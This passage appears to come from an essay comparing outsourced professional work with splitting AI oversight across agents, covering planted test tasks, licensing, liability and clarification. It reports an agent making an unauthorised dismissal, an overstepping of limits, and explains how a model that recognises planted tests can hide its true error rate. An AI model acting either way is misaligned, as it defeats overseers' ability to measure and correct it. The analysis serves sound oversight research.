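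Supervisors can also plant tasks with known answers among the real ones, as a law firm could do to test the person who checks its discarded documents. The professional record contains no published test of this method, so the case for it rests on argument alone. If an AI agent completes 300 planted tasks without an error, its true error rate on such tasks is probably below 1%. That would be a much larger test than most hospitals could give a radiologist.

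The method fails if the agent can recognise the planted tasks. Suppose it makes mistakes in 10% of its ordinary work, but recognises 80% of the planted tasks and makes no mistakes on those. The supervisor will measure an error rate of 2%. Bowkis and colleagues' file name is a crude example of a clue that reveals a test, and they warn that models may pick up clues a human reviewer wouldn't think to check. Planted tasks also need known answers, so they can't directly test the judgments that nobody knows how to check.

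### What a licence and a telephone provide

Clients who outsource to professionals have protections that depend little on how the work is split. A radiologist can lose their licence, a law firm can be sued for malpractice, and a review company with a bad reputation may lose clients. An AI agent faces none of these consequences. The studies of AI oversight described here didn't test substitutes for these protections, so what follows about substitutes is argument.

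Test results could replace a licence, and they could be more specific. The radiologist who misread Raisa Iordan's scan was qualified but had no experience with children. A developer could test a model separately on each kind of task, then repeat the tests whenever the model changed. But examiners can assume that a person who passes will make familiar kinds of mistakes, and that may not be true of a model.

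Liability would have to fall on the developer or on the organisation using the agent. Whoever is liable then has a reason to check the agent's work, but the J-M lawsuit suggests that liability doesn't establish how much checking is enough. Reputation works differently for AI systems because a serious mistake by one copy is evidence against all of them. That is useful to a buyer, but a new version has no record of its own.

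A radiologist in Greifswald who received an unclear request could call the referring doctor, and this may be the easiest protection to copy in an AI system. A protocol could let a worker send back a badly framed subquestion instead of answering it. The worker would have to recognise that something was missing, though, and GPT-5-mini did not identify any problem with its subtasks about gardening.

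Panavas and colleagues told their agents not to ask the user for clarification, which may have made some tasks harder than they would be in an office. But that instruction doesn't explain the unauthorised dismissal. The agent should have stopped and alerted one of the two people with authority, which it could have done by email.

### Were these trades too easy to split?

A sceptic could object that hospitals and law firms outsourced the tasks that were easiest to separate from the rest of their work, such as reading scans and reviewing documents. A scan comes with a specific question, and an email can usually be understood on its own. Susskind expected clients to keep paying leading firms for the work that needed their judgment. Deciding whether an AI agent is scheming may be much more like that work, because each piece of evidence could change the meaning of the others.

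This is a good reason to doubt that the favourable results apply to AI oversight. Greifswald's radiologists read remote scans about as accurately as local ones, but that is weak evidence about tasks with no natural boundaries. The unfavourable results are harder to dismiss. If six specialists can all leave out a misplaced artery because nobody asked about it, people who split a question that is harder to separate into parts should expect similar omissions.

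That reply works only for failures whose causes would also affect AI systems. AI systems don't get tired at night, and developers can give them the earlier scan. But unasked questions, shared blind spots and corrections that nobody passes on could all affect a system made of AI agents.

The two trades may also be less favourable test cases than the reply assumes. Buyers outsourced work to save money or cover staff shortages, not because anyone had shown that outsiders would judge it well. An oversight protocol designed to catch errors might avoid some of the failures, for example by requiring every worker to list what it had checked. The coroners' cases show how a split can fail, but not how often, because coroners investigate deaths and not the many remote readings that went well.
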